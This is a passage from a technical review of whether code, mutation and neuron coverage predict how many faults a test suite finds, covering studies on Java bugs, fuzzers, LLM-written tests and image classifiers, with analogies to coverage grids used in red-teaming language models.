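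Restricted range is a separate problem that affects both kinds of study. Suites of equal size differ less in coverage than suites of mixed sizes, and a correlation shrinks when one of its variables varies little. Suppose each extra percentage point of coverage adds one point to the mutation score on average, and everything else about a suite shifts its score with a standard deviation of 5 points. If coverage has a standard deviation of 20 points across suites of mixed sizes, its correlation with the mutation score is 0.97. If coverage has a standard deviation of 3 points among suites of equal size, the correlation is 0.51, even though each point of coverage still adds the same amount to the score.

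Restricted range could explain some of the drop that Inozemtseva and Holmes found. But it is a poor explanation for Joda Time, where the correlation fell to about zero, unless the suites of each size had almost identical coverage. The lower correlation is still valid, and it is useful to someone choosing between two suites whose coverage differs by only a few points, because it describes how often the one with more coverage will be better. How much each extra point of coverage improves a suite is a separate question, and a correlation is a poor way to answer it.

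Chen and colleagues recommend regression for that purpose. It can estimate how much detection changes with coverage at a given size, or test whether coverage improves a prediction that already uses size. Papadakis and colleagues had fitted such regressions to their suites of mixed sizes, with mutation score in place of coverage. Size and mutation score each helped predict detection, and using both worked better than using either alone. Size was the better single predictor for the Java bugs, and mutation score was better for the C bugs. Most of the predictions were only moderately good.

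Regression also works poorly when coverage and size rise almost together. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Namin and Andrews (2009), who found that they could not, in practice, build large suites with low coverage or small suites with high coverage. Without such suites, the data contain little information about the separate effect of coverage. Red teams can easily build both kinds, by writing 500 prompts for one cell of a grid or one prompt for each of 50 cells.

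### Three ways size could be involved

Whether to hold size constant depends on what causes what. Chen and colleagues describe several possibilities, and three of them look like this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

```
Size as common cause:     coverage ← size → faults found
Size as a step between:   coverage → size → faults found
Skill as common cause:    skill → coverage, size and faults found
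```

If suite size is the common cause, larger suites cover more and find more failures, but coverage itself has no effect. An analyst should then compare suites of equal size and expect the correlation between coverage and failures found to disappear.

If size is a step between coverage and detection, testers who aim for coverage write more tests and so find more faults. Suppose a red team notices 20 empty cells in its grid, writes 20 prompts to fill them and finds three new failures. The team found those failures because it aimed for coverage. Comparing suites of equal size would hide this gain, because the longer suite would be compared only with others that have as many prompts. To measure the full benefit of aiming for coverage, the analyst has to let size vary and report the extra testing effort separately.

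If skill is the common cause, more skilled testers write more tests, cover more and find more failures. Holding size constant removes only part of the influence of skill. Coverage might then predict failures well among suites of equal size, even if telling a less skilled tester to raise coverage would do little to help them find more failures. An experimenter could check this by assigning coverage targets to testers at random.

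A correlation could shrink at fixed size under any of the three diagrams, so the shrinkage alone can't show that size is a confounder. This is the paper's strongest argument. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state the causal model they assume and to explain why their statistic answers the question.

In the pool experiments, however, the causal model is known because the researchers built it. They chose the suite size and then drew the tests, so no tester was aiming for coverage and no suite had a more skilful author than another. Chen and colleagues themselves observe that in such a draw, size completely determines the distribution of both coverage and detection. Size is therefore a common cause of both, and it is legitimate to compare suites of equal size in those data. Papadakis and colleagues were entitled to call size a confounder in their experiment, but Chen and colleagues are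 right that this doesn't settle what role size plays when people write suites.

The choice between diagrams matters less for prediction. A coverage figure has to predict failures better than a count of the prompts does, so the analysis must account for suite size whichever diagram is correct. The choice becomes important once someone adds prompts to raise the coverage figure.

### Choosing tests by the coverage they add

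Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that selects tests by coverage and accounts for suite size afterwards. They used the 231 Java bugs from the 2018 study, but only the developers' own tests. For each bug, they drew tests at random until one covered something new, then added it to the suite. They repeated this until the suite covered everything the pool could cover, recording after each addition whether the suite detected the bug. They ran the whole procedure 100 times per bug. The baseline is a random suite with the same number of tests, whose chance of detecting the bug comes from the formula for p. They then repeated the experiment with mutants as the targets, keeping a test only if it killed a mutant the suite had not yet killed.

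This is still a comparison at equal size. In one version of their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe it as treating size as a covariate, a variable the analysis accounts for. Unlike in the disputed experiments, the search for coverage determines the suite size, and the random suites are used only for comparison.

Averaged over the bugs, coverage-guided suites were more likely to detect the bug than random suites of the same size. They also matched or beat mutation-guided suites until coverage was complete. But coverage is complete early, while many mutants are still undetected. The best strategy was to select tests by coverage first, then by mutants once coverage was complete. It did better than using mutants alone, and better than restarting the coverage search and adding the new tests to the existing ones. Google's developers use a similar sequence.

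Complete coverage was far from a guarantee that a suite would detect the bug. Chen and colleagues also reduced suites that detected the bug to smaller ones that still met the same criterion. The suites reduced by coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the bug, while most of those reduced by mutants kept it. A suite can therefore lose the test that finds the bug without losing any coverage.

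Suites with the same number of tests may not take the same resources to run, which is an obvious weakness in the comparison with random selection. A test that runs a lot of code is more likely to add coverage than one that runs a little, so the procedure probably favours large tests, and some of its advantage may come from running more code per test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tests is an unreliable proxy for the resources used, but they used it to stay comparable with earlier work.

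A recent experiment on code written by language models found much less benefit. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write short Python programs and collected 6,066 faulty ones, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger. Language models also wrote the test pool. The selection procedure was essentially the same, with 100 runs per fault and criterion.

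Suites with as much statement coverage as the whole pool triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, compared with 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutants. At equal effort, Hamidi and colleagues saw little improvement over random selection, and on one of the four benchmarks coverage-guided suites did no better. They think the tests in that benchmark already had such high coverage that the criteria could not improve the selection. A couple of tests may run every line of a short function, and coverage then can't help choose further tests. Coverage could guide more of the selection in the large Java programs. Tests might cover a red-teaming grid with a dozen broad categories as quickly as they cover a short function.

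The suites seldom caught the faults they triggered. Only about 1% to 2% of the faults led to a failed test, because the language models had usually written the wrong expected result. In red-teaming, an unreliable judge likewise misses failures that the suite triggers.

The Java experiment is good evidence for using coverage to choose the next test, but only partial evidence that coverage predicts how many bugs a suite detects. Coverage-guided suites reach more code and detect more bugs than random suites of the same size, so coverage should correlate with detection in a mixture of equal-sized suites of both kinds. However, an evaluator may well have to compare two guided suites or two random ones, and the averages don't show whether the one with slightly more coverage detects more bugs.

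It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from coverage itself. Keeping only tests that reach something new removes near-duplicates, and another rule that removes them might work just as well. Chen and colleagues did not compare coverage with a rule that only avoids similar tests.

### How closely a target is tied to a fault

Coverage helps to find a fault if tests that reach some target also tend to detect the fault. Chen and colleagues measure this with probabilistic coupling, the share of tests reaching a given target that also detect a given fault. If two tests reach a target and one of them detects the fault, the coupling is 0.5. A value of 1 means that every test that reaches the target detects the fault, and 0 means that none does.

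Earlier work had mostly treated coupling as all or nothing. Just's team counted a mutant as coupled to a bug only if the test that exposed the bug killed the mutant and the existing suite did not. A mutant that ten tests kill, nine of which detect the bug, could fail that standard, although a tester who set out to kill the mutant would very probably find the bug. All-or-nothing coupling makes even less sense for neural networks, because the same training procedure can produce networks that make different errors. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) therefore use a graded measure. They train each network several times and estimate how likely each input is to expose the fault.

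Chen and colleagues score a whole criterion, such as statement coverage, by the highest coupling between the fault and any of the criterion's targets. Across the 231 bugs, this score closely approximated the chance that a suite reaching every target would detect the bug, without simulating thousands of suites. The score can be too high or too low. If only one test reaches a target and it happens to detect the fault, the coupling is 1 based on a single test. If five targets each have a coupling of 0.2, the score is 0.2, but a suite with a separate test for each target would detect the fault with a probability of 67%, assuming the tests succeed independently.

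The measure is easy to apply to a red-teaming grid. For a weakness that shows up in the cell "fraud by role play", the coupling is the share of prompts in that cell that expose it. If one prompt in 20 exposes it, the coupling is 0.05, and a suite with a single prompt in the cell will miss the weakness 95% of the time, even though the cell counts as covered.

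## Does coverage rank different test generators correctly?

Most of the experiments so far drew their suites from a single pool of tests. But evaluators often have to choose between test generators, which can be people, programs or language models. Suppose two red-teaming tools each produce three suites of 100 prompts. Coverage could be a good guide to which tool finds more failures but a bad guide to which of one tool's suites finds the most, or the reverse.

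| | Coverage of the three suites | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40%, 45%, 50% | 12, 10, 8 |
| Tool B | 70%, 75%, 80% | 22, 20, 18 |

Tool B has higher coverage than tool A and finds more failures, so coverage picks the right tool. But within each tool, the suite with the highest coverage finds the fewest failures. The correlation between coverage and failures found across all six suites is 0.84, which would badly mislead someone choosing among tool B's suites. If tool A's suites had instead found 18, 20 and 22 failures and tool B's 8, 10 and 12, in order of increasing coverage, coverage would pick the best suite from each tool but the worse tool.

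### Thirteen writers of Java tests

Zhao and colleagues separated the two comparisons when they replicated the 2014 study of coverage and the 2018 study of mutation scores with tests written by language models. They used 11 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. The tests targeted 318 methods from 17 Java projects, and each method had a real bug that its developers had since fixed. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of each method and one from the buggy version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests, or about 12 per suite.

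A suite detects a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one. The main results are for suites written from the fixed code to imitate regression testing, in which developers test working code to catch later changes that break it.

The comparison between models used one data point per setting, consisting of the setting's average coverage and the share of bugs it detected. For the comparison within a model, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 methods from that model's results and calculated the correlation, across samples, between average coverage and the share of bugs detected.

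The correlations were typically below 0.2 within a model but much higher between models (see table). The last two columns of the table use only ten or three randomly chosen tests from each suite.

| Type of coverage | All tests | Ten tests per suite | Three tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Branch | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Modified condition | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

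With all tests, Kendall's tau between branch coverage and bugs detected was 0.76, so in about 88% of pairs the model with higher coverage detected more bugs. The mutation score did no better (r = 0.86).

These figures give every method equal weight. Zhao and colleagues also added up the branches of all methods before computing the percentage, so long methods counted for more. The correlation for branch coverage then fell to 0.54 with all tests and 0.35 with ten tests per suite. An evaluator using a red-teaming grid has the same choice between averaging coverage over risk categories and counting cells across the whole grid.

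The number of tests in a suite was only weakly related to the share of bugs it detected. The correlation was weak within models and about 0.4 between them, which could be chance with 13 data points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak relationship to their suites not being drawn from a project-wide pool. A language model writes roughly as many tests as a method seems to need, so 15 tests for a complicated method may be no more thorough than five for a simple one.

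The explanation is plausible, but the models also had little room to differ, since most of them wrote around ten tests per suite on average. The result also doesn't rule out that a second batch of tests for the same method would find something new.

### Comparing methods instead of suites

The low correlations within a model are weaker evidence against coverage than they appear. In each setting, the model wrote only one suite per method and version, with output randomness set as low as possible, so the 1,000 samples differ only in which methods they include. Zhao and colleagues never compared two suites that the same model had written for the same method.

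When samples are random, the correlation between their averages is the same, apart from chance, as the correlation across the individual items. The reported correlations therefore compare methods tested by the same model. A figure below 0.2 means that the methods a model's tests cover most fully are hardly more likely to be the ones whose bug the tests catch. However, methods differ in difficulty. Tests can easily cover a short method in full and still miss a subtle bug, while covering half of a long method may be enough to expose an obvious one.

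Testing whether coverage helps someone choose between two suites from the same red-teaming tool, both aimed at the same model, requires a different experiment. The closest evidence comes from the studies that drew many suites from one pool. Coverage predicted the number of failures found moderately well in some of these studies and almost not at all in others.

### When the code is already wrong

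When the models wrote their tests from the buggy code, the strong correlations between coverage and bug detection across models became weak. The correlations within models and in the pooled data were also weak.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the reason with a bug in StringUtils.equals, a method from the Apache Commons Lang library that checks whether two pieces of text have the same content. Java has several types for storing text, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should ignore the type. The buggy version hands the comparison to a built-in function that returns false whenever the types differ. One of the language models wrote a test for exactly this case from each version:

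```
Input to both tests:             "abc" as a String, "abc" as a StringBuilder
Correct result:                  true
Result of the buggy method:      false

Test written from fixed code:    expects true   (fails on the buggy method)
Test written from buggy code:    expects false  (passes on the buggy method)
```

Both tests reach the fault and trigger it. But the model that was given the buggy code treated the code's behaviour as correct and wrote the wrong answer into its test. That test passes while the bug is there and fails once someone fixes it. Covering more of the buggy code produces more such tests, so coverage rises but detection doesn't.

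Tests detect somewhat more faults when the model writing the expected results can't see the code. Hamidi and colleagues took test inputs that triggered a fault and had language models write the expected results from the task description alone. In the best case, the share of faults detected rose from 1% to 28.6%. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) also changes the coverage targets, measuring how many of the requirements in the task description the tests check. Suites that covered more requirements tended to detect more faults, even among suites of equal size. Tests guided by code coverage detected 18.2% and 23.5% of the faults in two benchmarks, although they triggered about three times as many.

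Coverage can still be useful in red-teaming, even though the target already has its faults, because red teamers don't normally infer from the model's behaviour what it ought to do. They take that from a policy on harmful content, which a judge applies. But if the judge shares the target's blind spots, for instance because both are versions of the same model, it may accept the target's faults as correct behaviour.

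### Ten fuzzers on real bugs

Fuzzers are a closer parallel to red-teaming, because they test programs that already contain bugs and do not have to predict the correct output. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them random variations on earlier ones. Checks built into the program report errors such as reading off-limits memory.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of 23 hours on each program. The runs took about 13 years of processor time and produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers merged the remaining duplicates by hand, which left 235. No fuzzer found any bug in seven of the programs.

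Böhme and colleagues followed each fuzzer on each program over time and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the average number of branches it had reached and the average number of bugs it had found. The mean correlation over the 17 programs with bugs was 0.91. They then ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found. After 23 hours, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.50.

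These figures are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The 0.91 comes from comparing early and late moments of the same run. Coverage and the number of bugs found can only grow as the run continues, so time has the same effect here as suite size had in the pooled Java experiments. The 0.50 comes from comparing different fuzzers after equal time, which is the comparison someone choosing a fuzzer needs.

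Böhme and colleagues also compared pairs of fuzzers whose differences were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance. When the differences in both branch coverage and bugs found were significant at the 5% level, the two measures disagreed about which fuzzer was better on 11% of programs. This test favours coverage, because someone who relies on coverage doesn't know whether the difference in bugs is significant. When only the difference in coverage had to be significant, the measures disagreed on 23% of programs, and a far stricter threshold reduced this only to 18%.

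The fuzzers had little room to differ in coverage. All of them started from inputs that the programs' maintainers supplied, and within 15 minutes they had reached most of the branches they would ever reach. Six of the ten also belong to the AFL family of fuzzers. Bugs kept turning up long after coverage had levelled off. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

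### How reliable is a ranking by bugs?

The agreement of 0.50 could come from the bug counts as well as from a failure of coverage, because bugs are rare and one lucky find can change a fuzzer's rank. *In Bugs We Trust* (2026), by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, again including Böhme, tested this on the same data. They kept nine fuzzers and 16 test programs, split the programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits, then did the same with new runs of eight fuzzers on Magma, a benchmark whose creators inserted many previously discovered bugs.

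| Ranking on one half, ranking on the other | FuzzBench (2022 data) | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs, bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On the 2022 data, coverage on one half of the programs predicted how generators ranked by bugs found on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted this ranking about equally well. Much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found between coverage and bug rankings therefore probably came from unstable bug rankings.

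A standard correction estimates how well two measures would agree if both were perfectly reliable:

```
corrected agreement = r(coverage, bugs) / √( r(coverage, coverage) · r(bugs, bugs) )
```

Magma gives 0.61 / √(0.78 · 0.60), or about 0.89. The 2022 data give 1.13, which is impossible for a correlation and shows how rough these estimates are with eight or nine fuzzers. Still, neither result suggests that coverage and bug-finding rank these fuzzers very differently on average.

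The average hides differences between programs, though. Madadi and colleagues report that a fuzzer may do very well on one program and poorly on another. On the 2022 data, bug rankings on two individual programs agreed at only 0.07. So coverage can identify a fuzzer that is good in general and still be wrong about which is best for a particular program.

This also helps reconcile the fuzzer study with the Java study. Zhao and colleagues averaged each language model's results over hundreds of methods before comparing the models, which smooths out luck and individual strengths. Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers separately on each program, so neither was smoothed out.

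### Ability as a common cause

The correlation of 0.86 between language models for branch coverage is based on only 13 points. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.96. This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes independent points, but two models appear twice and several others share a developer. The interval for statement coverage is 0.10 to 0.87, so the data are not enough to establish that branch coverage is the better measure. Branch coverage also stands out partly because its correlation was the highest of six, one for each combination of three types of coverage and two ways of averaging.

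Model ability is a likely common cause, like skill in the causal diagrams of the previous section. A more capable model understands the code better, so its tests reach more branches and also state more exactly what the code should return. The weak correlations within models fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they compare methods using the same model. Memorization could be another common cause, since the models may have been trained on the developers' own tests for these bugs.

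If a model's ability drives both its coverage and its fault detection, coverage can still rank models, but only while coverage varies with ability. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten settings of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with four prompts on 100 Python classes. Line and branch coverage were near 100% for every combination, although average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across the settings. The choice of model explained 3.9 times as much of the variation in mutation scores as the choice of prompt, but still only about 2% of the total. Most of the variation came from elsewhere, such as differences between the classes.

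Two test generators with similar coverage can also find very different numbers of bugs if one has information about where the bugs are. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash with tests that developers had written for the same Python projects. Average branch coverage was 82% for the model and 75% for the developers, but the model's tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs and the developers' tests caught five. The model had access to the patch that fixed each bug, while the developers had written general tests without knowing about it, so the result is weak evidence about who writes better tests.

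### Comparing red-teaming tools

These results all come from software testing, so applying them to red-teaming is an inference. They suggest that coverage is more useful for comparing tools of very different ability than for choosing between similar ones. An evaluator should give each tool the same budget, use an independent judge and average over several target models. A ranking from one target model may not hold for another, and coverage may not identify the best tool for a particular model.

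The link may also be weaker in red-teaming, where high coverage is easier to reach. A test reaches a hard branch in a program only if it satisfies every condition on the way there, so code coverage can show how capable a fuzzer or a language model is. Filling the cell "fraud by role play" takes only a prompt about fraud in the form of a role play, and almost any tool can produce one when given the list of cells. If every tool fills the grid, they all get the same coverage score, however much they differ in the failures they find.

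## Does neuron coverage predict the errors of a neural network?

Code coverage takes its targets from inside a program. Taking targets from inside a model in the same way might make them harder to reach than the cells of a grid. Researchers first developed this idea on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "the digit 7", and later applied it to language models. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards, but several directly tested, with suites of equal size, whether activity inside a network predicts its errors.

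### Counting active neurons

A network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each add up numbers from other units, using weights learned in training, and turn the sum into an output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring tests by the share of neurons they activate. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test inputs and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x, the definition is:

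```
neuron coverage = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|
```

(The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but the accompanying text makes clear that one input is enough.) Take a network with four neurons and a suite of two images that produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
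| Image 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image activates neurons 1 and 3 and the second activates neurons 1 and 2, so the suite's coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.65 the coverage is 50%, and with a threshold of 0 it is 100%.

Ordinary code coverage can't show how thoroughly such a network has been tested, because the same few lines of code do the arithmetic for every input. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code in each of 15 networks. At an activation threshold of 0.75, the same inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Earlier research had suggested that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so Pei and colleagues expected inactive neurons to represent learned rules that had not been tested. They checked this on a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits. Each picture activated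 about 84 neurons. On average, two pictures of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, while two pictures of different digits had 46.

DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It alters an input step by step, both to make several networks trained for the same task disagree about it and to increase coverage by activating a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement counts as a failure because at least one of the networks must be wrong. To test the effect of the coverage goal, Pei and colleagues compared runs with and without it three times, using 2,000 digit images. The goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point each time but reduced the number of failing inputs by 10% to 14%, in one case from 871 to 776.

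They accepted this loss because the failing inputs became more varied, and a tool can produce any number of failures with the same cause by making tiny changes to one failing image. However, they measured variety as the average distance between an altered image and the original. That distance rose by 7% to 30%, so the coverage goal led to bigger alterations, but it remained unclear whether the failures also had more causes.

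### What the later measures count

A single threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output. In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron's outputs over the training data and defined finer targets. One of their measures, k-multisection coverage, divides each range into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. They hoped that different sections would correspond to different functions of the network. If every neuron in the example above has a range of 0 to 1 and k is 5, there are 20 sections, and the two images reach seven of them, or 35%. Each input can reach only one section per neuron, so with the 1,000 sections per neuron used in the studies below, a suite of 100 images can cover at most 10%.

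Boundary coverage counts the regions below and above each neuron's training range that test inputs reach, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. An output outside the range means the network is in a state that never occurred in training, where errors seem more likely. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input.

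Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced surprise coverage in 2019. It measures how surprising an input is by comparing the activations it causes with those the training data caused. The likelihood-based version estimates how improbable the new activations are, and the distance-based version measures how far they are from the nearest training example. In both versions, the tester divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the suite reaches. By this measure, a good suite has inputs ranging from familiar to very surprising.

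Yuan and colleagues (2023) objected that thresholds and sections chop up continuous outputs arbitrarily, and that most measures treat neurons as independent although the neurons in a layer work together. Their Neural Coverage, or NLC, has no list of targets. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how strongly their outputs rise and fall together across the suite. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons:

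```
NLC of the layer   = (1 / m²) · Σ |cov(neuron i, neuron j)|   over all pairs i, j
NLC of the network = sum of the layers' scores
```

A suite scores highly if it spreads the neurons' outputs widely. Yuan and colleagues took a wide spread as a sign that the suite tests more of what the network can do.

### Early evidence and the return of suite size

The papers that proposed these measures mostly tested them with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a typical experiment, coverage rose when adversarial images were added to an ordinary test set, and the paper concluded that the measure responds to errors. But adding the images also doubled the size of the test set, which could itself have raised coverage.

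In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that adding ordinary images raised coverage about as much as adding adversarial ones. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who dispute fixing suite size.) They started with 5,000 ordinary images that covered 58.5% of the sections in one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

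Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage is related to how hard a network is to fool. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods and retrained it on the resulting adversarial images, which gave them 100 networks in total. For each network they measured the coverage of the standard test set and the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an image that could flip the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score (Kendall's tau between −0.16 and −0.29), so networks in which the test images activated more neurons were slightly easier to fool. Robustness also did not improve more in networks where the adversarial images had added more coverage.

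The study ran the same tests on different networks, whereas an evaluator compares different test suites on the same network. Networks with different architectures may activate different shares of their neurons for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. The result is therefore little evidence about which of two suites will find more errors in one network. It is some evidence against the idea that retraining on high-coverage tests makes a network more robust.

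Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges an image towards a wrong answer, by adding a reward for increasing coverage by activating more neurons. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the reward made the attack worse at producing adversarial images. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that raising coverage could make the images less natural and could even be associated with finding fewer faults.

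Also in 2020, Yan and colleagues compared the same attack, without the reward, with DeepHunter, a tool that searches for image changes that raise coverage. DeepHunter found fewer failures. When they retrained networks on its tests, coverage increased, but measures of the networks' quality, such as accuracy under attack, did not increase with it. Yang and colleagues repeated the work with four datasets and nine networks and confirmed both results. They also found that networks retrained on the DeepHunter tests that had raised coverage were not significantly better than networks retrained on the tests that had not.

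One of their findings is more favourable to coverage-guided testing. Retraining on images from the gradient attacks did not fix the failures that DeepHunter had found, or vice versa. So although DeepHunter found fewer failures, they were apparently of a different kind. Yan and colleagues had suspected that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient attacks cannot do. Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, and retraining on images from the gradient attacks still did not fix the failures it found. But a gradient attack searches directly for a wrong answer and differs from DeepHunter in many ways, so the comparison cannot show whether DeepHunter would do worse without coverage to guide its search.

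### Five hundred test sets of each size

Chen, Yan and colleagues ran the test most like the equal-size experiments on Java programs. They used nine pairs of a dataset and a network, including two networks for driving and one for speech. For each pair and attack method, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Each of these sets mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They correlated seven coverage measures with the share of inputs in each set that the network got wrong, and repeated the analysis for sets of ordinary inputs only.

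The table gives the Spearman correlations for four of the image networks with sets of 1,000. The mixed sets contain adversarial images from the widely used C&W attack.

| Network and dataset | Neuron coverage, mixed | Neuron coverage, ordinary | Strong activation, mixed | Strong activation, ordinary | Likelihood surprise, mixed | Likelihood surprise, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
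| ResNet-20, ten kinds of object | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| ResNet-32, 100 kinds of object | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet photographs | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

In the mixed sets, the measures that count neurons or sections mostly failed to predict errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues first correlated coverage with the share of adversarial inputs, which closely tracks the share of errors in these sets. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was negative in 45% of cases and moderate or stronger in only 3%. Strong activation coverage did best of these measures, with a moderate or stronger correlation in 17% of cases.

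Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better and reached at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. But its success depended on the upper limit that testers choose for surprise, beyond which an input is treated as irrelevant. Chen, Yan and colleagues had set this limit so high that it excluded no inputs. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth, the correlation with the share of adversarial images fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for the digits and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. They had no rule for choosing the right limit in advance.

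For ordinary inputs, none of the 61 correlations was even moderate, and 45 were not statistically significant. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors. The digit network gets 98.7% of its images right, so a set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, and that number hardly varies between sets. This explanation does not fit the two ImageNet networks, which misclassified about a third of the photographs and still had correlations between −0.21 and 0.19. Even there, small differences between sets are probably part of the reason, since the error rates of random sets of 1,000 photographs have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. The mixed sets varied much more, from almost no adversarial images to almost all adversarial images.

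The high correlations for surprise coverage therefore show that it can sometimes indicate how much of a test set is adversarial images. Any of the seven measures would have given an evaluator almost no information about which of two sets of ordinary images contains more errors.

### Grouping errors into faults

All these studies counted errors one by one. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, argued that this is misleading, because many images are misclassified for the same reason and a tester wants to find as many different reasons as possible. They therefore estimated the number of faults by grouping similar errors. In their preliminary experiments, neither coverage nor image diversity correlated significantly with the plain error rate.

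They worked with four image datasets and six combinations of dataset and network, whose accuracy ranged from 83% to 88%. For each combination they took four steps to estimate the faults:

1. They collected every image that the network misclassified, from both the training data and the test data.
2. They passed these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of photographs, which described each image by 512 numbers, or features. They added the correct category and the category that the tested network had chosen.
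3. They compressed these descriptions to fewer dimensions, so that groups would stand out.
4. They ran a clustering program that looks for dense groups of similar images and treats each group as one fault. It found between 85 and 187 groups per network. They discarded the 56 to 213 test images that fitted no group.

To check that the groups correspond to real faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. For each group, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the group's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. Accuracy on those remaining images rose from zero to an average of 67% for one network and 69% for the other. Accuracy on the other groups, which also started at zero, rose to only 28% and 30%. The errors in a group therefore seem to share a cause, at least in part. Some of the improvement on the other groups may come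 from retraining itself, since a retrained network makes somewhat different errors. Retraining the network without any extra images would have shown how much.

In the main experiment they drew 60 random subsets of the test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. For every subset they counted the groups from which it contained at least one image, and correlated this count with seven coverage measures and two measures of diversity. The diversity measure that did best, geometric diversity, starts from the VGG-16 features of the images:

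```
geometric diversity = det(V · Vᵀ)
```

V is a table with one row of features per image, and the determinant, det, gives the squared volume of the shape the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square and have a diversity of 1. If the second image instead has the features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first image's, the diversity drops to 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0. In a separate check, the measure rose steadily as Aghababaeyan and colleagues added categories to sets of 100 images.

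The table shows how many of the 30 tests, one for each network and subset size, gave a significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
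| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

In 210 tests, the seven coverage measures had 18 significant positive correlations with faults. Chance alone would produce about five if none of the measures were related to faults. With only 60 subsets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.15 would be detected only about one time in five. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a weak link between coverage and faults, but it makes a useful one unlikely.

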